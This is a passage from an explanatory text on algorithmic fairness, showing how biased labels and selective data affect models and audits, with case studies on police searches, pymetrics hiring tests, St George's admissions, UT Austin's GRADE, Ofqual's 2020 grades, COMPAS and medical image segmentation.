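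### When biased selection reverses the bias

In the examples so far, prejudice changed people's labels. When it affects only who enters the data, the result may be the opposite. Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that the more a decision-maker discriminates against a group, the more an algorithm trained on the selected cases can favour that group. They call this bias reversal.

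The main example is police searches. An officer sees recorded features, such as a pedestrian's age and location, and behaviour that nobody records. The officer searches white pedestrians if the probability of finding contraband is at least c, and Black pedestrians if it is at least c − τ, so a larger τ means more bias against Black pedestrians. The data show whether a pedestrian had contraband only if the officer searched them.

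Suppose 100 Black and 100 white pedestrians have the same recorded features. In each group, 20 people behave suspiciously and 10 of them carry contraband. Another 4 of the remaining 80 also carry it, so the true rate is 14% in both groups. An unbiased officer who searches only people with at least a 30% chance of carrying contraband would search the 20 suspicious people in each group and find it on half of them. A biased officer does the same with white pedestrians but searches all 100 Black pedestrians and finds contraband on 14% of them. A model trained on the biased officer's searches would therefore predict a risk of 14% for Black pedestrians and 50% for white ones. It favours Black pedestrians because it overstates the risk that white pedestrians carry contraband.

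The choice of label determines whether this happens. The table gives the model's prediction for the Black pedestrians in each case.

| What the model predicts | Training data | Officer unbiased | Officer biased | Effect of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds contraband | People searched | 50% | 14% | Reversed |
| Whether the officer searches | Everyone | 20% | 100% | Inherited |
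| Whether the officer searches and finds contraband | Everyone, with unsearched people counted as carrying nothing | 10% | 14% | Inherited |

The reversal depends on several assumptions. Outcomes must be missing for people the officer did not select, and the officer must use information missing from the file. The officer's prejudice must take the form of a lower threshold, though random errors in judging risk do not necessarily undo the result. Stereotypes, or judgements that are less accurate for one group, might produce a different result. The outcome must also be measured fairly, which rules out officers who plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore it on white ones. Finally, the model must use race or features that reveal it. If the features reveal race only partly, the effect can be in either direction.

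Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme for 2008 to 2013, covering more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only stops that led to a search, so they knew whether each person had contraband. They trained a model on one part of the data to predict contraband from the recorded features, race and the officer's stated reason for the stop. They then used the model to "undo" searches in the other part with the lowest predicted chance of finding contraband, setting different thresholds for Black and white people. They always kept half of the searches, but varied the proportion that were of Black people from 80% to 95%. Finally, they trained new models without the officer's reason, which stood in for the unrecorded information.

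As the simulated police became more biased, a model predicting contraband among those searched placed fewer Black people in the top half of predicted risk, while models predicting either of the other two labels placed more there. The simulation supports the mechanism, but the bias was artificial and the starting data came from real police searches, which may already have been biased. The theorem shows only that a reversed algorithm is less harsh on Black people than one trained on less biased searches would have been, not that the reversed algorithm is fair.

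The same reasoning applies when discrimination leaves a group with fewer records. In the earlier bank example, officers held group B to a higher standard, so its borrowers repaid more often. If the officers judged applicants' strength in interviews but never recorded it, a model would have only the repayment rates to learn from, so it would favour B, although 76% of all applicants in each group would repay. A manager who demands more of Black applicants will likewise hire Black employees who are stronger in unrecorded ways, and a model trained on employees' later productivity will rate Black applicants more highly. But Rambachan and Roth note that hiring algorithms commonly predict the manager's decision instead, and these algorithms inherit the manager's bias.

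## Hiring, admissions and exam grades followed from record to audit

Researchers can check whether a model in use has inherited a preference from old decisions only if they have its training data, its developers' tests and a record of whom it later rejected. Companies rarely share all of this, but pymetrics, which sold hiring tests to large employers, shared more than most. Its models passed a fairness test before launch and looked fair when researchers pooled their results, but for particular jobs, many recommended Black or Asian applicants much less often than others.

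### Hiring people who resemble current employees

Applicants to pymetrics's clients played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of about 4.2 million applications, which some 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

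For each client, pymetrics trained a model using at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative examples. The model scored each new applicant from 0 to 1 on how closely their play resembled that of the employees, and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended. Because positions received 2,404 applications on average, Bommasani and colleagues treat a missing recommendation as a rejection, although they could not see the employers' final decisions.

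The label therefore recorded whether someone already worked for the employer and was considered good at the job. Everyone labelled positive had got through an earlier round of hiring. People who would have done the job well but never got it could appear only among the random profiles, which counted as negative examples. Elkan and Noto's protein database had the same defect.

pymetrics knew that its clients' workforces might be skewed and tried to remove bias from every model. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) compared this to safety-testing a car before anyone drives it. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the test worked. They audited the company's code in 2020. pymetrics paid for the audit and employed four of the paper's eight authors, but the university team chose the tests and kept the final say over what it published.

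Pymetrics did not use race or sex to train its models. It ran each trained model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had reported their race and sex, with each legally protected group equally represented, and compared the groups' pass rates with cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores. Any model with an impact ratio below 0.8 failed, and the company searched for the most predictive set of game features that would pass. If it found none, it asked the client to reconsider which employees to use as examples, or gave up on the model.

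Wilson and colleagues tried to defeat this check with deliberately skewed sets of employees. They could not get an unfair model past it, and in some cases the search removed the bias they had introduced. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

### Why the pooled figures passed

Bommasani and colleagues first pooled all the applications, as pymetrics's own researchers had done in an earlier analysis. White applicants had the highest recommendation rate, and every other group's rate was at least 90% of theirs. Bommasani's team then looked at each position separately and counted it as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They also applied a correction for false positives, as Kline and colleagues had done.

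| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

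Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would show adverse impact against Black applicants. If every group applying to a flagged position had been recommended at the rate of that position's most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

Pooling can hide such gaps, much as it would hide the opposing gender gaps in Kline and colleagues' experiment. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

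| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 480 of 800 (60%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 60 of 200 (30%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

Pooling results across jobs can hide a gap even when no opposite gap offsets it. If a model recommends half of each group for nine of ten equal-sized jobs, but 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for the tenth, the pooled impact ratio is still 0.96.

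Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling across employers rests on a misreading of the US guidelines, which call for assessing discrimination job by job, although official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to allow pooling. Their argument seems right for this purpose, because someone who applies for a finance job doesn't benefit when the tool selects many people from their group for warehouse jobs.

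The impact ratio for Black applicants averaged 0.84 across positions, lower than the pooled ratio of 0.90. Part of the difference comes from the method, which compares each group with whichever group did best in that position. Because the best group varies, even white applicants averaged 0.96. The results also leave out the roughly 62% of applicants who did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this omission makes them undercount the positions with adverse impact.

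Results look worse for combinations of race and sex. Bommasani and colleagues found that 43.84% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, though this test is stricter because it compares each group with the best-performing of a larger number of groups. Wilson and colleagues had agreed with pymetrics not to test these combinations because US regulators do not treat them as separate protected groups.

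### What the pymetrics tests missed

Neither study establishes why models that had to reach 0.8 before launch fell below it in use. One likely reason is that the bias group consisted of people who had applied for other jobs. pymetrics matched them to the new job by language, device and sometimes region, but people who apply to be a software developer at one company may play the games differently from the general pool, a concern Wilson and colleagues raised in their audit. If this difference explains the gap, the problem is evaluation bias in Suresh and Guttag's narrow sense. The cut-offs also differed, since pymetrics tested at percentiles of the scores and Bommasani and colleagues used a fixed score of 0.5.

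Pymetrics said it also retested its models each year on real applicants and replaced any that failed. Wilson and colleagues considered this a reasonable safeguard, but their audit did not cover it.

The study does not prove that the current employees used as examples caused the racial gaps. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on those employees' race and could not see how pymetrics had developed each model. If a client's best-rated staff were mostly white, a model could have learned to favour a style of play more common among white people. But the gap could also arise with a racially balanced set of employees. Wilson and colleagues compared 64 game features between pairs of racial groups and found statistically significant differences in 17.5% of the comparisons with one test and 33.4% with another. A model that relies on any of the features that differ may recommend the groups at different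 rates. Researchers would need the employees' demographic data to separate the two explanations, and employers may be unwilling to share it.

Neither study measured whether the recommended applicants were better at the job. pymetrics judged a model's accuracy by how well it picked out people like the client's high performers, and Wilson and colleagues did not examine whether the games predict job performance. Some of the gaps might therefore reflect real differences in suitability, or the games might be irrelevant to the work. The evidence does not support the claim in Stanford HAI's summary that the tools "increase racial bias", because the study had no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without the tools.

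Because many employers used the same vendor, the same people could also be rejected repeatedly. The vendor, pymetrics, kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, that figure would be about 3%. A more careful baseline, which used each position's actual rejection rate, also predicted fewer people rejected from every position than there were. In Kline and colleagues' résumé experiment, where employers did not share a single screening system, the same kind of baseline fitted the data well.

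Bommasani and colleagues then had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. Under a more realistic assumption about which jobs people would consider, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

### A medical school's selection program

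A much older case shows what can go wrong when developers test a program only by its agreement with the people it replaces. St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program from 1982 to 1986 to help choose which applicants to interview. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 43*, Geoffrey Franglen, a staff member, based the program on past admissions data. The school made it the main tool for initial screening after its choices matched the selection panel's 90–95% of the time.

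Franglen wanted to save work and hoped to make selection more consistent, according to a 1988 British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, A. Burke and Joe Collier, told the Commission for Racial Equality that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European-sounding names. The Commission found that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or race. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988), part of the official record of Parliament, dates the Commission's report to 25 February 1988. By then the school had accepted that the bias was proven and had changed its procedures.

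The 60 applicants were 3% of the total, so the program could easily have discriminated against them and still agreed with the panel at a high rate. If it had learned all 60 rejections from the panel, correcting them would have lowered agreement by three percentage points, for example from 92% to 89%, and the fairer program would have looked less accurate. If the panel had treated these applicants fairly and the program had introduced the discrimination, all 60 could have been among the 100 to 200 disagreements that a 90–95% agreement rate implies for 2,000 applicants. Only a check of which applicants those disagreements involved would have revealed the pattern.

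Looking at the students the school admitted would not have helped much either. Times Higher Education's *Figure it out* notes that Black and Asian students seemed well represented in every year at St George's. A school can have a mixed student body and still refuse interviews to applicants it would have interviewed if they had different names.

People inside the school eventually exposed the problem. One of them, Collier (2020), recalls in *A racist episode* that most of his colleagues shunned him for it and that he heard he had lost any chance of becoming a professor.

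### Doctoral admissions in Texas

The computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin built a similar system about thirty years later, with better statistics and more human oversight. In *GRADE*, Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) describe a model that estimated how likely the department's admissions committee was to accept each PhD applicant. They trained it on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, using the committee's decisions to admit or reject as the labels.

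The inputs included grades, test scores, research area and the text of recommendation letters. One of the most influential was the applicant's last university. GRADE scored each university by how its earlier applicants had fared, starting from an estimated admission rate:

(α + admitted) / (α + β + admitted + rejected)

The constants α and β keep the estimate from being 0% or 100% when a university has had few applicants. If α is 1 and β is 9, a university with ten past applicants, all rejected, gets an estimate of 5%, and one with five out of ten admitted gets 30%. GRADE used the log odds of this estimate. Any past preference for certain universities entered the model twice, through the labels and through this feature. The model also used a list of "elite" and "good" universities drawn from a survey of the faculty.

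In 2013 the department used GRADE to sort 588 new applications. It marked 27 as likely admissions, 148 as possible and 413 as likely rejections. Committee members had to review only the 148 possible admissions in full. For the others, they could check the model's score, which took about a fifth of the time, and write a full review if they disagreed. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that this cut reviewing time by 74%.

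Waters and Miikkulainen then tested GRADE against the committee's 2013 decisions. Its accuracy was 87.1%, but a model that rejected everyone would have scored 84.4%, only about 16 applicants fewer, because the committee admitted just 92 people. They acknowledge that the accuracy figure means little by itself, and point out that GRADE could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes.

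Those mistakes, however, were disagreements with the committee's decisions, and the committee had seen GRADE's scores before deciding. When a reviewer checked a score and did not object, the evaluation recorded the model's score as the reviewer's own. A reviewer who accepted a poor prediction would therefore have made GRADE look more accurate. The 2012 trial was less affected by this problem because reviewers did not see the model's output, but the detailed results come from 2013.

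GRADE gave no weight to applicants' sex, ethnicity or national origin when the researchers offered these as features, and they took this as a sign that the department admitted people on "academic merit". The result is some evidence against a large, direct penalty for any group. But GRADE's training method drops features that add little to the others, so the model can give ethnicity no weight while using a university or a phrase in a letter that carries some of the same information. The result also cannot show that the committee chose the best researchers, because the evaluation did not follow how admitted students performed and nobody could observe how the rejected applicants would have done.

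The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, according to Texas Standard, but announced this only in December, in reply to criticism on Twitter. Inside Higher Ed reported that few people had heard of the system before then. In a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, the department mentioned the "potential to encode bias" but no measured bias. The published test could not have shown whether GRADE was biased, because it treated the committee's choices as correct.

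Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental résumé-screening tool because it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The company had trained the model on résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men. Engineers removed the effect of specific terms but could not be sure that the model would not discriminate through others. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The tool predates the large language models that some employers now use to screen résumés.

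### Exam grades without exams

In 2020 England cancelled its GCSE exams, usually taken at about 16, and its A levels, usually taken at 18 and used by universities to select students. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how the exams regulator replaced them. Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students in each subject.

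The teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of A levels graded A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Ofqual wanted a common standard because some schools were likely to be more generous than others. It chose a model that predicted the spread of grades for each school and subject from the school's own past results. For A levels, the model used three years of results and adjusted them if the new students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned the predicted grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

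Suppose the model predicts 10% A*, 30% A and 60% B for a class of 20. The two top-ranked students get an A*, the next six an A and the other twelve a B. If the school had no A* in the subject in the past three years, and this year's students had similar earlier results, the model would normally predict none. An exceptional student would then miss the top grade because of other students' results. For classes with fewer than 15 students, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades, since it had too little data for a reliable prediction.

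This process passed on an old inequality more directly than GRADE did, although it was not a model trained person by person. Poorer pupils in England get lower grades on average, partly because of unequal opportunities, and this lowers the results of schools with many such pupils. Ofqual knew this, and its report states that the process was "not intended to reduce existing inequalities" but should not widen them either.

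To test the model, Ofqual predicted 2019's results from earlier years and compared the predictions with the real grades. It compared eleven methods and chose one of the most accurate. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of students at schools with at least ten students in the subject got a predicted grade within one grade of the real one. For GCSE English and mathematics, the figure was at least 99%. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking.

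The test overstated how accurate the predictions would be in 2020. Nobody had asked teachers to rank students in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks. The predictions therefore started with the correct order of students in each school, taken from the exam they were meant to predict. Ofqual acknowledges that its accuracy figures assume correct rankings. If teachers ranked some groups too low in 2020, this test could not have detected it.

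Ofqual also checked for unfairness by measuring how far the predicted share of high grades at each school differed from the actual share, and whether the errors were related to pupils' sex, ethnicity, special educational needs or poverty. The relationships were mostly tiny. In GCSE English language, the predicted share of pupils at grade 4 or above was 0.08 points too low for a school with one percentage point more girls than average. The strongest relationship in the other subjects was in GCSE history, where a ten-point increase in the share of white pupils eligible for free school meals went with an overestimate of 1.6 points.

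These are good results if the aim is to predict the grades that exams would have produced, as Ofqual said it was. They do not show that the grades were free of historical bias. If students at poorer schools get lower grades because they had worse teaching, a model that predicts those grades exactly has no error for the check to find. The check also used whole-school averages, so it could miss a strong student held back by a weak school's record if another student's grade was too high. In a normal year, the strong student could have overcome that record by doing well in the exam.

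Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that, in actual use, the model adjusted teachers' grades by similar amounts across socio-economic groups. The adjustments were larger for better-off students at A and A*, and larger for poorer students at lower grades. But this compares the model with teachers' estimates, which had their own biases that Ofqual could not measure without exam results.

A decision on 17 August 2020 replaced the calculated grades with the teachers' grades (Ofqual, *Letter to Heads of Centre*, 2020). Students kept the calculated grade if it was higher (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

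## How biased test labels distort each measure

St George's, the Texas department and Ofqual all tested their models against the decisions or grades they wanted to reproduce. The two-group example includes both the intended and the recorded labels, so it can show how such a test distorts each measure.

### Two models scored on the same test

Suppose the employer tests two models on new applicants with the same make-up as before. Each group has 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified, and the managers overlook 150 of the qualified applicants in group B. One model copies the managers' decisions exactly. The other, the correct model, accepts every qualified applicant and nobody else.

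| | Copying model, recorded labels | Copying model, intended labels | Correct model, recorded labels | Correct model, intended labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 100% |
| True positive rate, A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate, B | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False positive rate, B | 0% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
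| Share accepted, A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share accepted, B | 35% | 35% | 50% | 50% |

The copying model gets a perfect score and satisfies equalised odds, although it rejects 150 qualified people from group B. The correct model disagrees with the managers about those 150, which lowers its measured accuracy by 7.5 points. The managers recorded 650 applicants from group B as unsuitable and the correct model accepts 150 of them, so its measured false positive rate for that group is 150/650, or 23%. An employer who has only the recorded labels would prefer the copying model for its accuracy and reject the correct one as unfair to group A.

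Equalising the false positive rates would make the correct model worse. The employer could do this by accepting about 115 unqualified people from group A, which would raise that group's rate to 23% too. The model would then pass the fairness test because it favours group A.

A model can copy the managers' decisions exactly only if its inputs reveal which qualified applicants they turned down. If the inputs reveal only who is qualified, ordinary training with a cut-off of 0.5 removes the bias and produces the correct model, as Blum and Stangl found. An employer could easily be in this second situation. It would then see a false positive gap and might try to close it.

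Real models also make mistakes of their own. A model that accepts 90% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group satisfies equalised odds on the intended labels. If its mistakes are unrelated to the managers', its true positive rate on the recorded labels is still 90% in both groups. But its false positive rate is 10% for group A and 28% for group B, because it accepts 135 of the 150 overlooked applicants, whom the recorded labels mark as unqualified. The true positive rate is only reliable if the two sets of mistakes are unrelated. The copying model misses exactly the people the managers missed, so its true positive rate for group B appears to be 100% when it is really 70%.

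Demographic parity compares only the share of each group accepted, so the test labels don't affect it. The copying model has a gap of 15 points and an impact ratio of 0.70, and the correct model has no gap. The better model has the smaller gap here because the two groups are equally qualified. If only 350 people in group B had really been qualified, the correct model would have had the 15-point gap.

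Calibration, like accuracy, depends on the labels. In one set of simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, the model stayed calibrated for the disadvantaged group at every level of bias when calibration was measured against the biased label.

### Why selection bias is different

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, work out which measures remain valid under each kind of bias. They imagine a fair world that nobody can observe directly and treat the dataset as a distorted copy of it. They consider a model good if it would be accurate in the fair world.

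For label bias, they assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's true label and group. The earlier formula for qualified people marked as unsuitable (a share v) then gains a second term, for unqualified people marked as suitable (a share w):

P(Y = 1 | x) = (1 − v) × P(T = 1 | x) + w × [1 − P(T = 1 | x)]

Bias in the test labels doesn't change which people are in the file or what their features are. A model bases its predictions on the features, so the share of each group it accepts doesn't depend on the test labels. The measurement of demographic parity is therefore correct, while any measure that compares predictions with labels can be wrong.

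Selection bias changes who is in the test file. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are qualified, and 400 of the qualified ones hold a licence. Nobody else has one. A model accepts everyone with a licence, which is 40% of each group. But the test file is missing half of group B's qualified applicants with licences and half of those without.

| | Group A | Group B, everyone | Group B, as in the test file |
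|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 750 |
| Accepted | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) | 200 (27%) |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model treats the groups alike, but the test shows a 13-point gap in the shares accepted. Favier and colleagues prove that a larger dataset does not remove such a gap. If one group's favourable cases are more likely to be missing and the other group is unaffected, even the fair model will show a gap, unless the features carry no information about the label. To close the gap in this file, the employer would have to accept another 100 people from group B who have no licence, at most 50 of whom are qualified.

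Equalised odds still holds in this example because whether someone is missing depends only on their group and whether they are qualified. If it also depends on their features, equalised odds can fail too. Suppose the 250 missing people include all 100 who are qualified but have no licence. The model then identifies every qualified person left in group B's file, so its true positive rate for that group rises to 100%, compared with 80% for group A.

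Favier and colleagues suggest that selection bias may have played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The administration's data relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people were quicker to report foreign nationals than Dutch nationals for the same behavior, the data would overstate foreign nationals' share of fraud.

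Even when demographic parity is measured correctly, it may not be the right target. Favier and colleagues give an invented dataset of 63 men and 37 women in which women with a master's degree or a doctorate get the favourable label two thirds as often as men with the same degree. The overall rates are 71% for men and 27% for women. If the men's labels are right and women should do as well as men with the same degree, the corrected rate for women is 41%. The remaining gap of about 30 points arises because 84% of the men have a higher degree, compared with 46% of the women. People who think equal degrees should bring equal chances would accept that gap, unless they also regard unequal access to degrees as part of the injustice.

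### Scoring the same models on fair and biased tests

Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, tested this reasoning on real student records. They chose datasets in which male and female students passed at nearly the same rate, and assumed these records were fair. One dataset covers 649 students on a Portuguese course. Two others come from Open University courses, one in science and technology with 7,040 students and one in social science with 7,632.

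The researchers then added bias at ten levels. For label bias, they lowered the scores of boys or men and recalculated who had passed. At the middle of the scale, the penalty was a quarter of the full range of scores. For selection bias, they removed people in several ways. "Self-selection" removed boys or men, especially those with low scores, as when only the strongest members of a group apply for a job. "Malicious selection" removed boys or men who had passed and girls or women who had failed.

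They trained three kinds of model, with and without eight methods for reducing bias, and scored every model on both the original and biased versions of its test set. Besides accuracy, demographic parity and equalised odds, they used two measures of fairness between individuals. Consistency compares each person's prediction with those of the five most similar people. The generalised entropy index measures how unevenly a model's errors and favourable predictions are spread across individuals.

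| Measure | Uses the labels | On a test with label bias | On a test with selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Distorted | Distorted |
| Equalised odds | Yes | Distorted | Distorted, but less than most |
| Generalised entropy index | Yes | Always understated unfairness | Distorted |
| Demographic parity | No | Unchanged | Distorted |
| Consistency | No | Unchanged | Distorted, but less than most |

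Selection bias never caused errors as large as those from label bias, but the direction of its errors varied. On demographic parity, self-selection made models look fairer to boys and men than they were, because the boys and men left in the test set were unusually strong. Malicious selection made models look less fair.

Testing on biased labels also gave the wrong ranking of the corrections. On the science and technology course with label bias, the two methods that did best on the original labels looked poor on the biased ones. Both change a model's least confident predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group. Other methods, including removing sex from the inputs, looked good on the biased labels but had lost a great deal of accuracy on the original ones. Men made up 82% of the students on that course, so the penalty corrupted an unusually large share of the labels. Removing sex worked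 better on the other datasets.

With selection bias, the methods that did best on the original data hardly changed the scores on the biased test. The model in the licence example behaves the same way, since a fair model should show a gap on a lopsided file. Methods that forced the gap to zero discriminated against the other group. Legast and colleagues found no general rule for recovering the fair score from a biased one.

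These results assume the original grades were fair, which nearly equal pass rates do not prove. The added penalty was also simpler than real prejudice, since it lowered everyone's score by the same amount apart from random noise. But *ABCFair* (2024) reports the same reversal on a dual-label dataset, which has both a biased and a less biased label for each person. Methods that did better on the biased labels did worse on the less biased ones, where the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy also disappeared.

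### Arrests as a record of offending

Even without a second set of labels, researchers can calculate how wrong a measure could be. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, using data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on defendants in Broward County, Florida.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 with arrests over the following two years. It counted any score above "low" as high risk. A false positive here is someone rated high risk who was not arrested again.

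| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| High risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| High risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

These rates count defendants as having reoffended if they were arrested again, and as not having reoffended otherwise. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Some of the 1,488 white defendants without a new arrest may therefore have reoffended without being caught.

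Let α be the share of all white defendants who are hidden offenders in this sense. For simplicity, Fogliato and colleagues assume that nobody was arrested for a crime they had not committed and that the record for Black defendants is complete. The second assumption can be loosened, because α can also stand for the extra share of offenders hidden among white defendants compared with Black defendants.

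Write a for the share of white defendants who were rated high risk and not rearrested, and b for the share rated low risk and not rearrested. The true false positive rate must lie between these limits:

(a − α) / (a + b − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ a / (a + b − α)

All hidden offenders leave the denominator, because they did reoffend. The lower limit applies if COMPAS rated every one of them high risk, since each then stops being a false positive. The upper limit applies if it rated them all low risk. With c for the share rated low risk and rearrested, and d for the share rated high risk and rearrested, the limits for the other error are:

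c / (c + d + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (c + α) / (c + d + α)

Fogliato and colleagues set α to 0.12 because police rearrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones. If another 12% of the white defendants, about 294 of 2,454, reoffended without being rearrested, the two groups' true reoffending rates would be equal. For the false positive rate, a is 0.142 and b is 0.464, so the limits are 0.022/0.486 and 0.142/0.486, or about 5% and 29%. The table adds a middle case, in which COMPAS rated these hidden offenders high risk as often as it did white defendants in general.

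| Hidden white offenders rated high risk | False positive rate | False negative rate | High-risk people who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of 294 | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| 102 of 294 | 21% | 52% | 71% |
| All 294 | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |

In all of these cases, White defendants still have a false positive rate at least 15 points lower than Black defendants and a false negative rate at least 8 points higher. Fogliato and colleagues prove that the true gaps cannot both be smaller than the gaps in the arrest records. If fewer than 23% of the hidden offenders were rated high risk, the false positive gap shrinks but the false negative gap grows. Above about 52%, the false positive gap grows and the false negative gap shrinks. Between those percentages both gaps grow, as in the middle case.

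The error rates here are unequal even though the rates of reoffending are assumed to be equal. This weakens a common defence of COMPAS. Critics of ProPublica argued that unequal error rates follow from unequal rates of reoffending, and some treated them as a harmless by-product. The critics also pointed out that a high-risk rating meant much the same for both races, since 59% of white and 63% of Black defendants with that rating were rearrested. But these figures count only rearrests. In the middle case, 71% of the white defendants rated high risk would have reoffended, so the same rating would understate the danger from white defendants.

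Very little hidden offending can overturn such a finding. COMPAS passed a standard statistical test of calibration by race, but it would fail if there were 20 hidden white offenders, all with a score of 8. If no more than about a tenth of the offenders at any one score could be hidden, it would take 30. A second risk model, which Fogliato and colleagues built from Pennsylvania sentencing records, failed the test but would have passed if 1,001 white reoffenders, 6.9% of the white total, had escaped arrest.

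The limits cover every possible value, however unlikely, and they can be very wide. With α at 0.12, the chance that COMPAS ranks a random white reoffender above a random white non-reoffender could be anything from 51% to 84%, compared with 69% in the arrest data. The limits also depend on the assumptions. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduced the limits by computer and then tried other assumptions, including the opposite case, where every error is a false conviction. It warns that an analysis of this kind can give "a false sense of security" if its assumptions are unrealistic.

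The problem remains even when researchers analyze only violent crime, where police have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes also varies with the offender's race, though researchers had often treated these arrests as a nearly unbiased record.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in building ProPublica's dataset raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the recorded gaps in those rates still hold, but it might change the hidden share needed to equalise reoffending.

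### Image labels and the "biased ruler"

In medical imaging, researchers can sometimes pay experts for a second, better set of labels and measure the distortion directly. A segmentation model outlines a structure such as a tumour by labelling every point in a scan. Researchers then score how well its outline overlaps with a reference outline, often with the Dice score:

2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A perfect match scores 1. Expert outlines are expensive, so many datasets use outlines drawn by another model.

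*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* calls the resulting problem a "biased ruler". Its breast cancer dataset has both expert and automated outlines for 1,506 patients, and the automated ones are less accurate for younger women. The researchers trained a model on the expert outlines and scored its predictions against each set. The gap between age groups looked 40% larger when measured against the automated outlines. Part of the gap was real, since tumours in younger patients were harder to outline. Training on the automated outlines instead widened the gap measured against the expert outlines from 4.0 points to 6.6, which is the amplification mentioned earlier.

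In a study of neck scans, automated labels made the gap between age groups look smaller but more certain. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) scored one model's predictions for 76 scans against expert outlines and then against outlines from a second model. The average Dice score rose from 0.897 to 0.973, because both models had learned from some of the same expert labels and made similar mistakes. None of 63 tests for differences by sex, race or age was statistically significant on the expert outlines, but 11 were on the automated ones, all of them for age. Scores within each age group varied about four times less on the automated outlines, so a tiny difference between groups was enough to reach significance. The sample included only about 20 Black patients, too few to rule out a racial gap.

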